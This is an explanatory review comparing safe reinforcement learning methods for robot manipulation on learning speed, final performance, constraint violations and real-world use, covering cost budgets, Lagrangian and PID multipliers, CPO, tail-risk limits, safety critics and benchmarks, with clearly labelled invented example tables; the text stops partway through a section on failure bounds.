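# Comparing safe reinforcement learning methods for robot manipulation on learning speed, final performance, safety and real-world use

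## What is being compared, and on which measures

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot learns a task by trial and error, earning reward for doing it well, while respecting stated limits on harm. Robot manipulation covers tasks done with robotic arms and hands, such as gripping, pushing, inserting, pouring and assembling. Researchers who work on both compare methods by how fast the robot learns, how well it does the task after training, how often and how badly it breaks the limits, and whether the method works on a physical robot. Different methods can do best on different measures, and researchers don't agree on which measure should decide a comparison.

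### A box and a glass

In a simple example task, a robot arm has to push a box across a table to a marked square, with a drinking glass close to the path. The arm follows a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement. One attempt is an episode, which ends when the box reaches the square or the time runs out. During the episode the arm collects reward, a number that encodes the task. The reward can be simple. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) train a classifier to recognise the finished task and give a reward only on completion. The sum of rewards over an episode is the return. Most formulations multiply later rewards by a discount factor, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

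Learning means running many episodes and shifting the policy towards the actions that brought a higher return. In *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation*, Kroemer, Niekum and Konidaris (2020) model the problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts: the states, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward function and the discount factor.

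Early in training, the arm moves almost at random and can knock over the glass. Many researchers therefore train in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm, the box and the glass would move. A simulated glass can fall ten thousand times at no expense, whereas on a real table each fall breaks a glass and each episode takes real time. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) identifies costly data collection and safety risk as the two things that hold back learning on physical robots.

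### Why manipulation is a special case

A wheeled robot can cross a room under the rule "touch nothing", but a robot arm can't move a box under that rule. As Kroemer and colleagues explain, the motors move only the arm, so the robot must make contact with an object and then push it. The physics changes abruptly each time contact begins or ends, and a small difference in position can have a large effect on the outcome.

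*Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) calls a task contact-rich when it needs sustained, changing contact in which motion and force depend on each other. This includes box pushing but not obstacle avoidance, which the robot can finish without touching anything. For contact-rich tasks, a safety rule has to specify how hard, where and for how long the robot may press. The survey suggests limiting the size of the force, how quickly it rises and its impulse (force accumulated over time). Limiting position alone is not enough, because the force can climb while the arm barely moves. This happens, for example, when the box jams against a raised table edge and the controller still commands a point beyond that edge.

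Harm also includes more than collisions. In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) model damage to the robot and the objects around it from impacts, drops, crushing, pulling, heat, cold and spilled liquid. They point out that most simulators record none of this damage, so a policy that reaches the goal by breaking something counts as a success. In their software, every object starts with a health score of 100. Whenever the mechanical load on an object exceeds a threshold, the software multiplies the excess by a fragility factor and subtracts the result from the score. It can weight impacts and steady pressure differently, because a paper cup, for example, survives a fall better than a squeeze.

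### Cost, budget and violation

To put harm into the mathematics, researchers add a second number next to the reward. This is the cost, which the environment gives for unsafe events. In the box task the cost might be 1 the first time in an episode that the arm or the box touches the glass, or that the pushing force passes 20 newtons, and 0 if neither happens. The problem then becomes a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

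$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and the cost for taking action a in state s at step t, γ is the discount factor, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes. The cost budget d is the highest average cost per episode at which a policy still counts as safe. The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the budget. A task may have several costs, each with its own budget. Staying far below d does not improve a policy's ranking, so a policy that uses the whole budget beats a lower-cost one if its return is even slightly higher.

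A violation is an event or episode in which the robot breaks a stated limit. A policy can commit violations and still stay within its cost budget. In *CRAX*, a simulated benchmark made up mostly of navigation and walking tasks, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) average each finished policy's cost over 128 test episodes and call the policy safe if the average is below 25. Some of the tasks add a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit, so a robot that speeds for an average of 24 steps per episode counts as safe. Whether 25 is strict or lax depends on what incurs cost, so a violation count means little without the study's definition.

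### Hard and soft limits, during and after training

A robot may never break a hard constraint. A joint's torque limit is a natural candidate, since exceeding it once can ruin the hardware. A soft constraint allows some violations, within a budget or with a limited probability. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) distinguish three levels of safety: constraints are guaranteed to hold at every step, hold with at least a given probability, or are only encouraged. They put the cost budget of the constrained Markov decision process in the weakest level because it limits only the average cost.

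Two policies can have the same average reward and damage but differ in how often they exceed a damage limit, as a toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage; a move to the right stops both. Under a hard limit of 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, doing 5 units of damage in every episode. If the limit applies only to average damage, the best policy goes left each time with probability 5/6. Average reward and average damage are still 5, but one episode in six does no damage and about one in three does more than 5 units.

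The formulations are related. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the chance of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A policy that averages 0.05 unsafe steps per episode therefore has an unsafe step in at most 5% of episodes. The expected number can be larger than the chance, because a single episode can contain dozens of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a suitable cost can enforce a limit on probability, but that the two kinds of constraint are not equivalent.

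When a method enforces safety matters as much as how strictly it does so. Training-time safety concerns the robot's behaviour while it is still learning, and a policy that is safe once trained may have broken many objects along the way. Wachi and colleagues sort algorithms by this distinction. Those that limit a cumulative cost usually aim for safety once learning has converged, while those that limit every step typically try to guarantee it during training too. The difference may matter little in practice for a policy trained in a simulator, but mistakes made while training on a physical arm can cause real damage.

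### Four measures

Learning speed is how much experience, in steps, episodes or robot time, a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

Final performance is how well the trained policy does the task. Studies report it as average return or as the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, regardless of what else happens during the trial.

Safety is how often and how badly the robot breaks its limits, during training, afterwards or both.

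Real-world use covers whether a policy works on a physical robot and how much human help it needs. Some policies are trained in simulation and then run on the robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. Others learn on the robot itself, and their results also include the human intervention rate, the share of robot steps in which a person takes over.

Success and safety should be judged together. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed each task in *ManiGuard*, a benchmark of household tasks, so that a policy can succeed unsafely or fail safely. They report the safe success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without breaking any limit. They also record engagement, or whether the robot touches a task object at all, because an arm that never moves would otherwise have a perfect safety record. Zhang and colleagues ask for at least task success, violations,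 the severity of those violations, efficiency, and the variation across seeds (the random starting points of training runs).

### The main families of method

Penalties and constrained optimisation both penalise the policy for unsafe behaviour. Penalty methods subtract a penalty with a fixed weight from the reward, while the Lagrangian method raises the weight as long as the policy exceeds its safety limit. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a fixed weight needs tuning and provides no guarantees. Learned safety critics are networks that estimate from experience how likely an action is to lead to a violation, so that the robot can avoid risky actions. Safety filters check each proposed action and change it if it would break a limit. Model-based learning builds a predictive model of how the robot and the objects move and uses it to choose or rehearse actions. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement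 Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), model-based methods usually learn more efficiently than model-free ones, although accurate models are hard to build.

Human-supervised learning trains the policy on the physical robot, with a person ready to take over. In Luo and colleagues' system, the operator steers the arm with a hand controller whenever a correction seems useful, the policy learns from those corrections, and a low-level controller limits the motion during contact. They report near-perfect success on most of their tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A single system can combine methods from different families, such as a penalty, a filter and a human supervisor.

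### Three policies, several winners

The figures below are invented. They describe three policies for the box task, all trained in a simulator and then tested 100 times there and 100 times on a physical arm.

| Invented figures | Quick | Strong | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes needed to reach 70% task success | 400 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Violating episodes up to that point | 90 | 210 | 30 |
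| Task success, simulator | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| Trials with a violation, simulator | 8% | 25% | 2% |
| Safe success, simulator | 80% | 73% | 73% |
| Task success, physical arm | 62% | 55% | 70% |

Quick learns fastest, Strong completes the most tasks in the simulator, and Careful has the fewest violations and holds up best on the physical arm. Quick has the highest rate of safe success, while Strong and Careful tie at 73%. Strong nearly always delivers the box, but in 23 of its 96 successes it hits the glass or pushes too hard. Most of Careful's failures come from leaving the box short of the square.

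Under a cost budget, the best policy depends on the size of the budget. The cost in this task is 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 for one without, and the average costs in the simulator tests are 0.08 for Quick, 0.25 for Strong and 0.02 for Careful. All three policies meet a budget of 0.30, and Strong has the highest task success. A budget of 0.10 rules out Strong, and Quick then has the highest task success. Only Careful meets a budget of 0.05, and no policy qualifies if no violations are allowed. The comparison of training violations also depends on the unit, since Strong has more than twice as many as Quick in total but fewer per episode (17.5% against 22.5%).

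### Five views

Of the five main ways researchers compare safe reinforcement learning methods, the most common in simulated benchmarks is to rank finished policies by their return, provided that the average cost stays within a budget. Others count every violation made during learning, arguing that a flawless final policy does not repair what the robot broke while learning it. Researchers who take a stricter view, which has roots in control engineering, require that the robot never break a limit, and only then compare how well it performs.

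Under a fourth view, the measure is the share of tasks completed without harm. Peng and colleagues apply it to vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Under a fifth view, the measure is how much robot time and human help a method needs before it works on a physical robot. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a real arm on five tasks, evaluates learning by autonomous success, human intervention and execution efficiency, and does not measure harm separately.

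## Judging the finished policy by its return within a cost budget

One reason to rank finished policies by return within a cost budget is that it keeps reward and cost separate. If a designer subtracts 5 points of reward each time a robot arm touches a glass, nobody can tell from the penalty alone how often the trained arm will touch it, because that depends on how much reward the touches make possible. With a budget of one touch per ten episodes, the designer sets the limit directly and the algorithm has to find the penalty that meets it. Users can also set the budget to suit the job. A warehouse that moves cardboard can accept more contact than a laboratory full of glassware, and the same method can train a policy for either.

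The ranking leaves out safety violations during training, which is easy to defend when the policy is trained in a simulator. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject cost budgets above zero but also judge only the learned policy, because they assume that training happens in simulation or another setting where violations are contained.

### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost. The price is a number λ, called the multiplier, and the policy learns to maximise its return minus λ times its cost. Suppose that sliding the box close past the glass earns one extra unit of reward for each unit of cost. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut pays. At λ = 1.5 it doesn't, and the arm learns to go the long way round. The method looks for the price at which the average cost just meets the budget, by repeating four steps:

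1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Measure the average return and the average cost.
3. Change the policy so as to raise return minus λ times cost.
4. Change the multiplier according to how far the measured cost Ĉ was from the budget d:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

Here η is the step size. If the old multiplier is 0.70, the step size 0.02, the measured cost 50 and the budget 25, the new multiplier is 0.70 + 0.02 × (50 − 25) = 1.20. The update takes the maximum with zero because a negative multiplier would reward the robot for doing harm.

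The invented series below continues this example from a multiplier of zero.

| Round | Measured cost (budget 25) | Change in λ | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | +0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 50 | +0.50 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 35 | +0.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 10 | −0.30 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 5 | −0.40 | 0.70 |
| 7 | 15 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 40 | +0.30 | 0.80 |

The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, so it grows as long as the cost is above the budget and peaks when the cost has come down to 25, in round 4. The policy then meets the budget, but the multiplier is too high, and the arm becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier falls only while the cost is below the budget. Once it has fallen far enough, shortcuts again gain more reward than they lose in penalties, and the cost rises above the budget. Whether the finished policy counts as safe can therefore depend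 on when training stops, since a run meets the budget if it ends after round 7 but not if it ends after round 8.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents a set of simulated tasks and a library of 16 algorithms, describes how sensitive the method is to its settings. A large step size causes strong oscillation, and a small one slows convergence. A high starting multiplier makes early exploration safer but can stop the robot from completing the task, whereas a low one delays the search for safe behaviour.

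### PID control and constrained policy optimisation

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy in 2020 that borrows the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller from control engineering. The ordinary multiplier responds only to the accumulated excess, which is the integral part. The PID version adds two more terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,e + K_I \textstyle\sum e + K_D\,\Delta C\big)$$

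Here e is the current excess of cost over the budget, ΔC is the rise in cost since the previous round (zero if the cost fell), and the three K values are weights. The proportional term drops as soon as the cost drops, without waiting for the running sum to shrink. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is still rising towards the budget. Ji and colleagues found that this version achieved returns close to those of the ordinary Lagrangian method and went far over the budget less often. However, it has three weights to tune, and too large a proportional weight brings the oscillation back.

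Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced in 2017, solves a new constrained problem at each update instead of carrying over a penalty weight from the last one. It estimates the return and cost of policies close to the current one, then moves to the policy with the highest estimated return whose estimated cost is within the budget. CPO considers only nearby policies, a set called the trust region, because the estimates hold only for small changes. If no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO takes the step that lowers cost the most, regardless of reward. Because the estimates are approximate, the true cost can still exceed the budget.

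### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making the constrained formulation the standard one and released Safety Gym to test methods under it. Its three simulated robots drive or walk to targets, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding hazards. The protocol records the average return per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Any method that meets the cost budget ranks above those that exceed it. Of two methods that meet it, one wins if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other.

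The main result was that CPO kept to the budget less reliably than Lagrangian versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), two standard algorithms that keep each change to the policy small. The original 2019 code showed the same pattern when Ji and colleagues compared implementations on four navigation tasks. CPO's average cost was between 2.0 and 3.7 times the budget of 25, while TRPO-Lagrangian's was between 0.8 and 1.04 times. CPO earned more reward on all four tasks, but under the protocol reward does not count once a method is over budget. Part of CPO's excess came from the code, since its average cost was between 1.1 and 1.75 times the budget in Ji and colleagues' own implementation.

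### From navigation to hands and arms

Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, added manipulation tasks. In one of them, *ShadowHandOverSafeFinger*, one robotic hand throws an object to another, and a step costs 1 if any of three forefinger joints leaves a set range. A simpler version limits a single joint to 10 degrees either side of centre, although the joint can move 20. The cost therefore depends on a limit that the designers set well inside the joint's normal range, and exceeding it causes no damage.

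In Safety-Gymnasium's *FreightFrankaCloseDrawer*, an arm on a mobile base has to close a drawer, and each step with the base inside a forbidden rectangle on the floor incurs a cost of 1. The cost in *FreightFrankaPickAndPlace* has the same form. Neither cost depends on force or contact, so a robot that slams the drawer incurs no cost if its base stays outside the rectangle. The main comparison of algorithms also left out manipulation. It used 54 environments, of which 40 were navigation tasks and 14 were tasks with a speed limit.

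*ReDMan* (Geng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) moved the protocol entirely to manipulation, with more than ten tasks for dexterous hands, including pulling blocks from a Jenga tower and lifting two bottles out of a row of five. Policies that meet the cost budget still rank above those that don't, but those that meet it are now ranked only by return, no longer by cost rate.

The comparison covers eight algorithms on four throwing tasks that limit the forefinger's joints. The table gives reward first and cost second for four of the eight algorithms. P3O is a penalty method whose multiplier rises steadily to a fixed maximum.

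| Method | Hand to hand, three joints (budget 40) | Hand to hand, one joint (budget 30) | Overhand to underarm, three joints (budget 40) | Overhand to underarm, one joint (budget 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4.6 / 32.4 | 6.2 / 29.5 | 21.6 / 34.7 | 2.7 / 29.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 17.4 / 27.7 | 22.4 / 71.2 | 25.5 / 65.6 | 24.1 / 64.4 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 3.6 / 29.4 | 5.2 / 28.5 | 0.3 / 3.3 | 3.8 / 32.6 |
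| P3O | 21.9 / 40.5 | 21.9 / 31.3 | 22.7 / 47.3 | 20.1 / 55.8 |

Under ReDMan's rule, CPO ranks first on three of the four tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on the other, the reverse of the order that Ray and his co-authors found in navigation. CPO is also the only one of the eight methods that stays within the budget on every task. But on the last task, CPO ranks first with a reward of 2.7, while PPO-Lagrangian earns 24.1 at about twice the permitted cost. On the first task, P3O exceeds the budget by about half a unit and therefore ranks below TRPO-Lagrangian, which earns a sixth of P3O's reward. P3O would have ranked first with a budget of 41. Nothing about a finger joint makes 40 steps out of range acceptable and 41 unacceptable, so these rankings partly reflect where the designers set the limit.

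Geng and colleagues found PPO-Lagrangian the best of the methods they tried on six further tasks, where the limits concern the surroundings. In the bottle task, it earned far more reward than ordinary PPO, which ignores cost. They suggest that safety and success can go together in such tasks because leaving the neighbouring objects undisturbed also makes the hand's task easier. *RBGA* (2026) tests a newer method on the same four throwing tasks from the benchmark.

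If the cost budget is too loose, it does not affect which policies qualify. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Objects Manipulation in Safety-Critical Coordinated Tasks*, Khan, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a simulated Panda arm grasp and lift objects near an obstacle, with a cost of 1 for every step in which the robot touched the obstacle. Ordinary PPO had an average cost of 13.11 and the Lagrangian version 10.96. The budget was 25, so both policies qualified, and the Lagrangian version's lower cost makes no difference in a ranking by return. It is also hard to attribute the lower cost to the constraint, because the multiplier falls towards zero while the cost stays under the budget, and Khan and colleagues give no spread across seeds to rule out chance.

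A similar study with camera images, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation in Human-Centered Environments*, reports an average cost of 15.26 and a reward of about 30 for constrained PPO, against 18.03 and about 35 for ordinary PPO. Ordinary PPO would be the better policy with a cost budget of 20 but would exceed a budget of 16.

*SafeVLA* (2025) applies the Lagrangian method to a vision-language-action model. Its simulated household robot has to find an object, pick one up, or find one and fetch it, and it incurs cost for unsafe events such as collisions. The main baseline, FLaRe, fine-tunes the same kind of model by reinforcement learning on reward alone. Compared with FLaRe, SafeVLA reduced the average cost per episode from 12.4 to 1.9 when finding, from 7.1 to 0.4 when picking up and from 43.4 to 8.1 when fetching, a reduction of 84% overall. Task success was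 slightly higher on all three, averaging 81% instead of 78%. This is stronger evidence for the approach than the Panda result, because the costs differ by a wide margin and success didn't suffer. The robot still incurs about 8 units of cost in an average fetching episode, and whether that is tolerable depends on which unsafe events produced them.

### What an average hides

One weakness of a budget on average cost is that the cost signal may not reflect damage. Suppose a robot is working near a glass and each step of contact has a cost of 1. A brush that leaves the glass standing then has the same cost as a blow that shatters it, and leaning gently on the glass for 25 steps has 25 times the cost of the blow. A signal that grows with force or damage, as in the health scores of *OopsieVerse*, can fix this.

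The other weakness is that cost is averaged over episodes, which a better signal doesn't change. In Wagner and colleagues' results on a navigation task, where a simple robot drives to targets around hazards, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 17, well under the customary budget of 25. But 79% of its episodes had no cost, so the other 21% must have averaged about 81, more than three times the budget.

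The customary cost budget of 25 is set by convention rather than by measurement. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) uses it in three simulated suites, where costs represent things as different as running too fast and entering a hazardous area. In a contact task, the budget doesn't show whether the glass would survive, and the contact time it allows depends on the control rate. At 20 commands per second, 25 contact steps last 1.25 seconds, while at 100 they last 0.25 seconds.

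Wagner and colleagues argue that when any violation would be catastrophic, using a positive budget confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. When they raised the budget of existing methods from 0 to 15, the policies on easier tasks became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. On harder tasks, reward rose modestly, but safety again clearly declined.

Setting the budget d to zero causes a problem for the Lagrangian method: measured cost can't be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. If it starts too low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the robot becomes too cautious and stays that way. In Wagner and colleagues' tests with a zero budget, PPO-Lagrangian still violated the constraint in more than half of the episodes on two navigation tasks.

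### Limits on the tail, the probability or each step

Defenders of the budget can keep most of the approach but limit a different quantity. In an invented example, two policies for the box task are charged for each step in contact with the glass. Steady brushes the glass for 20 steps in every episode, never with more than 2 newtons. Rare doesn't touch it in 95 episodes out of 100, but in the other five it pins the glass against the wall for 400 steps with a force of 40 newtons. Both policies have an average cost of 20 steps per episode.

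| Limit | Steady | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 20, passes | 20, passes |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of episodes at most 25 | 20, passes | 200, fails |
| At most 1% of episodes with a cost above 25 | 0%, passes | 5%, fails |
| Force on the glass at most 20 newtons at every step | 2 newtons, passes | 40 newtons, fails |

The worst-10% figure is the conditional value-at-risk, a measure of tail risk that averages the cost over a chosen share α of the worst episodes. For an episode's total cost C it is

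$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - z,\ 0)\big] \Big\}$$

For Rare, the worst ten episodes in a hundred are five with a cost of 400 and five with a cost of 0, so their average cost is 200. The measure equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks. A designer can therefore use α to set how much weight rare high-cost episodes get.

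A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold. It is easy to explain to a user ("no more than one episode in a hundred"), but it doesn't measure how far a bad episode exceeds the threshold. If Rare's five bad episodes had a cost of 26 each, it would fail the chance constraint by the same margin, although its conditional value-at-risk would be only 13. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues showed in 2018 that a Lagrangian multiplier can enforce either a chance constraint or a limit on conditional value-at-risk.

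A per-step constraint applies at every moment, so safe behavior elsewhere in the episode or in other episodes can't offset a violation. It can also be stated in physical units. An engineer can relate a limit of 20 newtons to what a particular glass can withstand, and check it with a force sensor. But a per-step constraint doesn't account for harm that builds up, such as wear or heat from many contacts that are each permitted. A cumulative budget is better suited to that kind of harm.

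Limits on rare events also need more data than limits on averages. Ji and colleagues collect 20,000 steps for each update of most of their algorithms, or 20 episodes of a 1,000-step task. The worst 5% of that batch is a single episode. If a policy broke the glass once in a hundred attempts, about four in five batches would contain no breakage, and the multiplier would fall during those batches.

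## Counting every violation made while learning

If two robot arms end up with equally good policies, a ranking of finished policies puts them level, even if one broke two glasses while learning and the other broke two hundred. On a physical robot the difference matters, partly because each breakage interrupts training. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) describes a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person has to wipe up the milk and put a carton back before the robot can collect more experience. If each clean-up takes ten minutes, two hundred accidents add about 33 hours to training and two add 20 minutes, so two methods that need the same number of steps can finish more than a day apart.

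A robot that keeps adapting to new objects never reaches a final policy. Researchers who count every violation therefore prefer the method that caused fewer violations during learning when two methods end up equally good.

### What to count

The simplest measure is the total number of violations during training, counted in steps or episodes. The CRAX benchmark also reports an integral of violations over training. The Safety Gym protocol uses a cost rate, the average cost per training step, which makes runs of different lengths comparable. But a method that learns slowly can have a low cost rate and still do more damage in total.

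Researchers can also report the share of episodes that exceed the cost budget and the size of the excess, since a method can reduce one without reducing the other much. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new rule for adjusting the Lagrangian multiplier on a task in which a simulated car pushes a box. The violation rate during training was 62% with the PID rule and 42% with the new rule, but the average size of the violations fell only from 12.4 to 11.7.

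Thananjeyan and his co-authors combine success and safety in one ratio:

$$\frac{\text{successes so far} + 1}{\text{violations so far} + 1}$$

Adding 1 to each count avoids division by zero. The ratio penalizes inactivity only lightly. An arm that never moves scores 1, the same as an arm with 100 successes and 100 violations. An arm with 20 successes and no violations scores 21, slightly more than the 20.1 for an arm with 200 successes and nine violations.

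### The longest unsafe run

A total doesn't show whether the unsafe steps came one at a time or all together. For this purpose, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC):

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{\tau \in D}\ \frac{d_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big]$$

Here D is a batch of episodes collected between two policy updates, d is the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost in episode τ, and l is the length of that episode. The highest value in each batch is the batch's score, and EMCC is the average score over all batches.

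Eckel and his co-authors illustrate the measure with two trajectories of similar total cost, one with a run of 8 unsafe steps and the other with no run longer than 3. Dividing by the episode length of 50 steps gives 8/50 = 0.16 and 3/50 = 0.06. A batch containing both episodes scores 0.16. The argument for penalising long runs is that a long stay beyond the limit does more harm than a few brief crossings, and that the robot learns more about where the limit lies from brief crossings.

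In their experiments, a simulated point moves towards the centre of a circle that it should not enter. On the hardest version of this task, CPO had the same cost rate (0.11) as WCSAC, a variant of the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm that limits the conditional value-at-risk of the cost. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which corresponds to unsafe runs of 10 and 25 steps in a 50-step episode. These are averages over three seeds, and the study includes no robot arms.

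A policy with a low EMCC can still be unsafe. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian had an EMCC of only 0.19 in the last third because it crossed the forbidden circle by the shortest route. Its finished policy had an average cost of 9, above the limit of 5, whereas WCSAC's had almost none. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

Like any count of contact steps, EMCC ignores force. Brushing a glass with 1 newton for 8 steps gives 0.16, while hitting it with 60 newtons for 3 steps gives only 0.06. The measure also adds little when the first violation ends the episode, as it does in many manipulation tasks. Every unsafe run then lasts one step, so counting failed episodes is just as informative.

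The invented figures below compare two methods that learn equally good policies for the box task. Each step in contact with the glass has a cost of 1, the budget is 5 per episode, and the policy changes after each batch of ten episodes. The short touches occur in every batch, and the long ones occur in 15 different batches.

| Invented figures | Many short touches | Few long touches |
|---|---|---|
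| Training episodes (50 steps each) | 400 | 200 |
| Episodes with contact | 100 | 15 |
| Consecutive contact steps in each of them | 4 | 20 |
| Total contact steps | 400 | 300 |
| Cost rate | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Episodes over budget | 0% | 7.5% |
| Successful episodes | 250 | 120 |
| Success-to-violation ratio, by episode | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| EMCC | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The method with few long touches does better on both totals and on the ratio, while the other method does better on cost rate, episodes over budget and EMCC. Which method is the right choice depends on how the harm arises. If any touch can tip the glass over, the number of episodes with contact matters most, and 15 such episodes are far better than 100. If the glass breaks only under lasting pressure, the length of each touch matters more.

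### How a safety critic works

A safety critic warns the robot of violations before they happen. In *Recovery RL* and several related methods, its estimate of the risk follows this rule:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The cost c is 1 if the robot is violating the limit at step t and 0 otherwise. The risk is 1 during a violation. At any other step, it is the expected risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor. The robot observes only the violation itself, and training then raises the estimated risk of the actions that led to it. With a discount factor of 0.7, an action that is certain to knock over the glass has a risk of 0.7 if the glass falls one step later, 0.49 if it falls two steps later and 0.34 if it falls three steps later.

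The discount factor and the threshold determine how early the warning comes. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) used a default discount factor of 0.7 and rejected actions with a risk above 0.1. If an action is certain to cause a failure six steps later, its risk is 0.118 and the robot rejects it. At seven steps the risk is 0.082 and the robot goes ahead. For an arm that receives 20 commands per second, six steps give 0.3 seconds of warning, which may be too short to stop a heavy load. A higher discount factor gives an earlier warning but also makes more actions look risky.

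### Rejecting an action or handing over control

SQRL, a method from Srinivasan and his co-authors, divides learning into two phases. In pre-training, the robot practises an easier task in a setting that tolerates failures, such as a simulator, and the critic learns from those failures. In fine-tuning, the robot learns the target task. At each step it draws several possible actions, discards those above the risk threshold and chooses among the rest. If all exceed the threshold, it takes the least risky one.

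In the manipulation task, one of three tested, a simulated five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube without dropping it. Pre-training covered quarter turns, and fine-tuning added another eighth of a turn. SQRL was compared with SAC without a safety critic and with four earlier approaches to risk, including CPO. SQRL dropped the cube least often, but SAC rotated it better, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to SQRL's excessive caution. On a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to walk faster, SQRL fell about 5% of the time during fine-tuning and SAC about three times as often.

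They also proved that the risk stays below the threshold throughout fine-tuning, assuming that the critic's estimates are exactly right and that pre-training covered every state and action the robot meets later. A hand that has practised quarter turns and must now turn the cube further will probably meet states and actions that pre-training didn't cover.

If the arm is already pressing against the glass, every action the task policy suggests may be risky. Recovery RL therefore adds a second policy, trained only to reduce risk. It takes over when the critic's estimate exceeds the threshold and hands control back once the task policy's proposals are safe again. The task policy learns only from reward. When the recovery policy steps in, the training data pair the action the task policy proposed with what actually happened, so the task policy can learn that such proposals gain nothing. Without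 this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks against five earlier safe methods and an unconstrained baseline, with ten seeds each. In the two manipulation tasks, a gripper had to lift a red block out of a group without toppling any block, and in one task it also had to avoid a moving obstacle. Across the six tasks, the best version of Recovery RL had a success-to-violation ratio 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On the block tasks, this held only when the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the motion, and the version without a model did much worse.

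The physical experiment used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to use overhead camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, over three runs per method. This shows that a learned critic can work from images on real hardware. But the robot didn't have to move an object, and a ban on all contact is easier to specify than the right amount of contact.

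### What a bound on failures promises

Early in training, a safety critic has seen few failures, so it can underestimate risk and allow dangerous actions. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained the critic to overestimate risk instead. Their training objective raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data, so the critic rates unfamiliar actions as more dangerous than familiar ones.

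For this method they proved a bound on the total number of failures after T training steps:

$$\text{failures}(T) = \mathcal{O}\big(\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T}\big)$$

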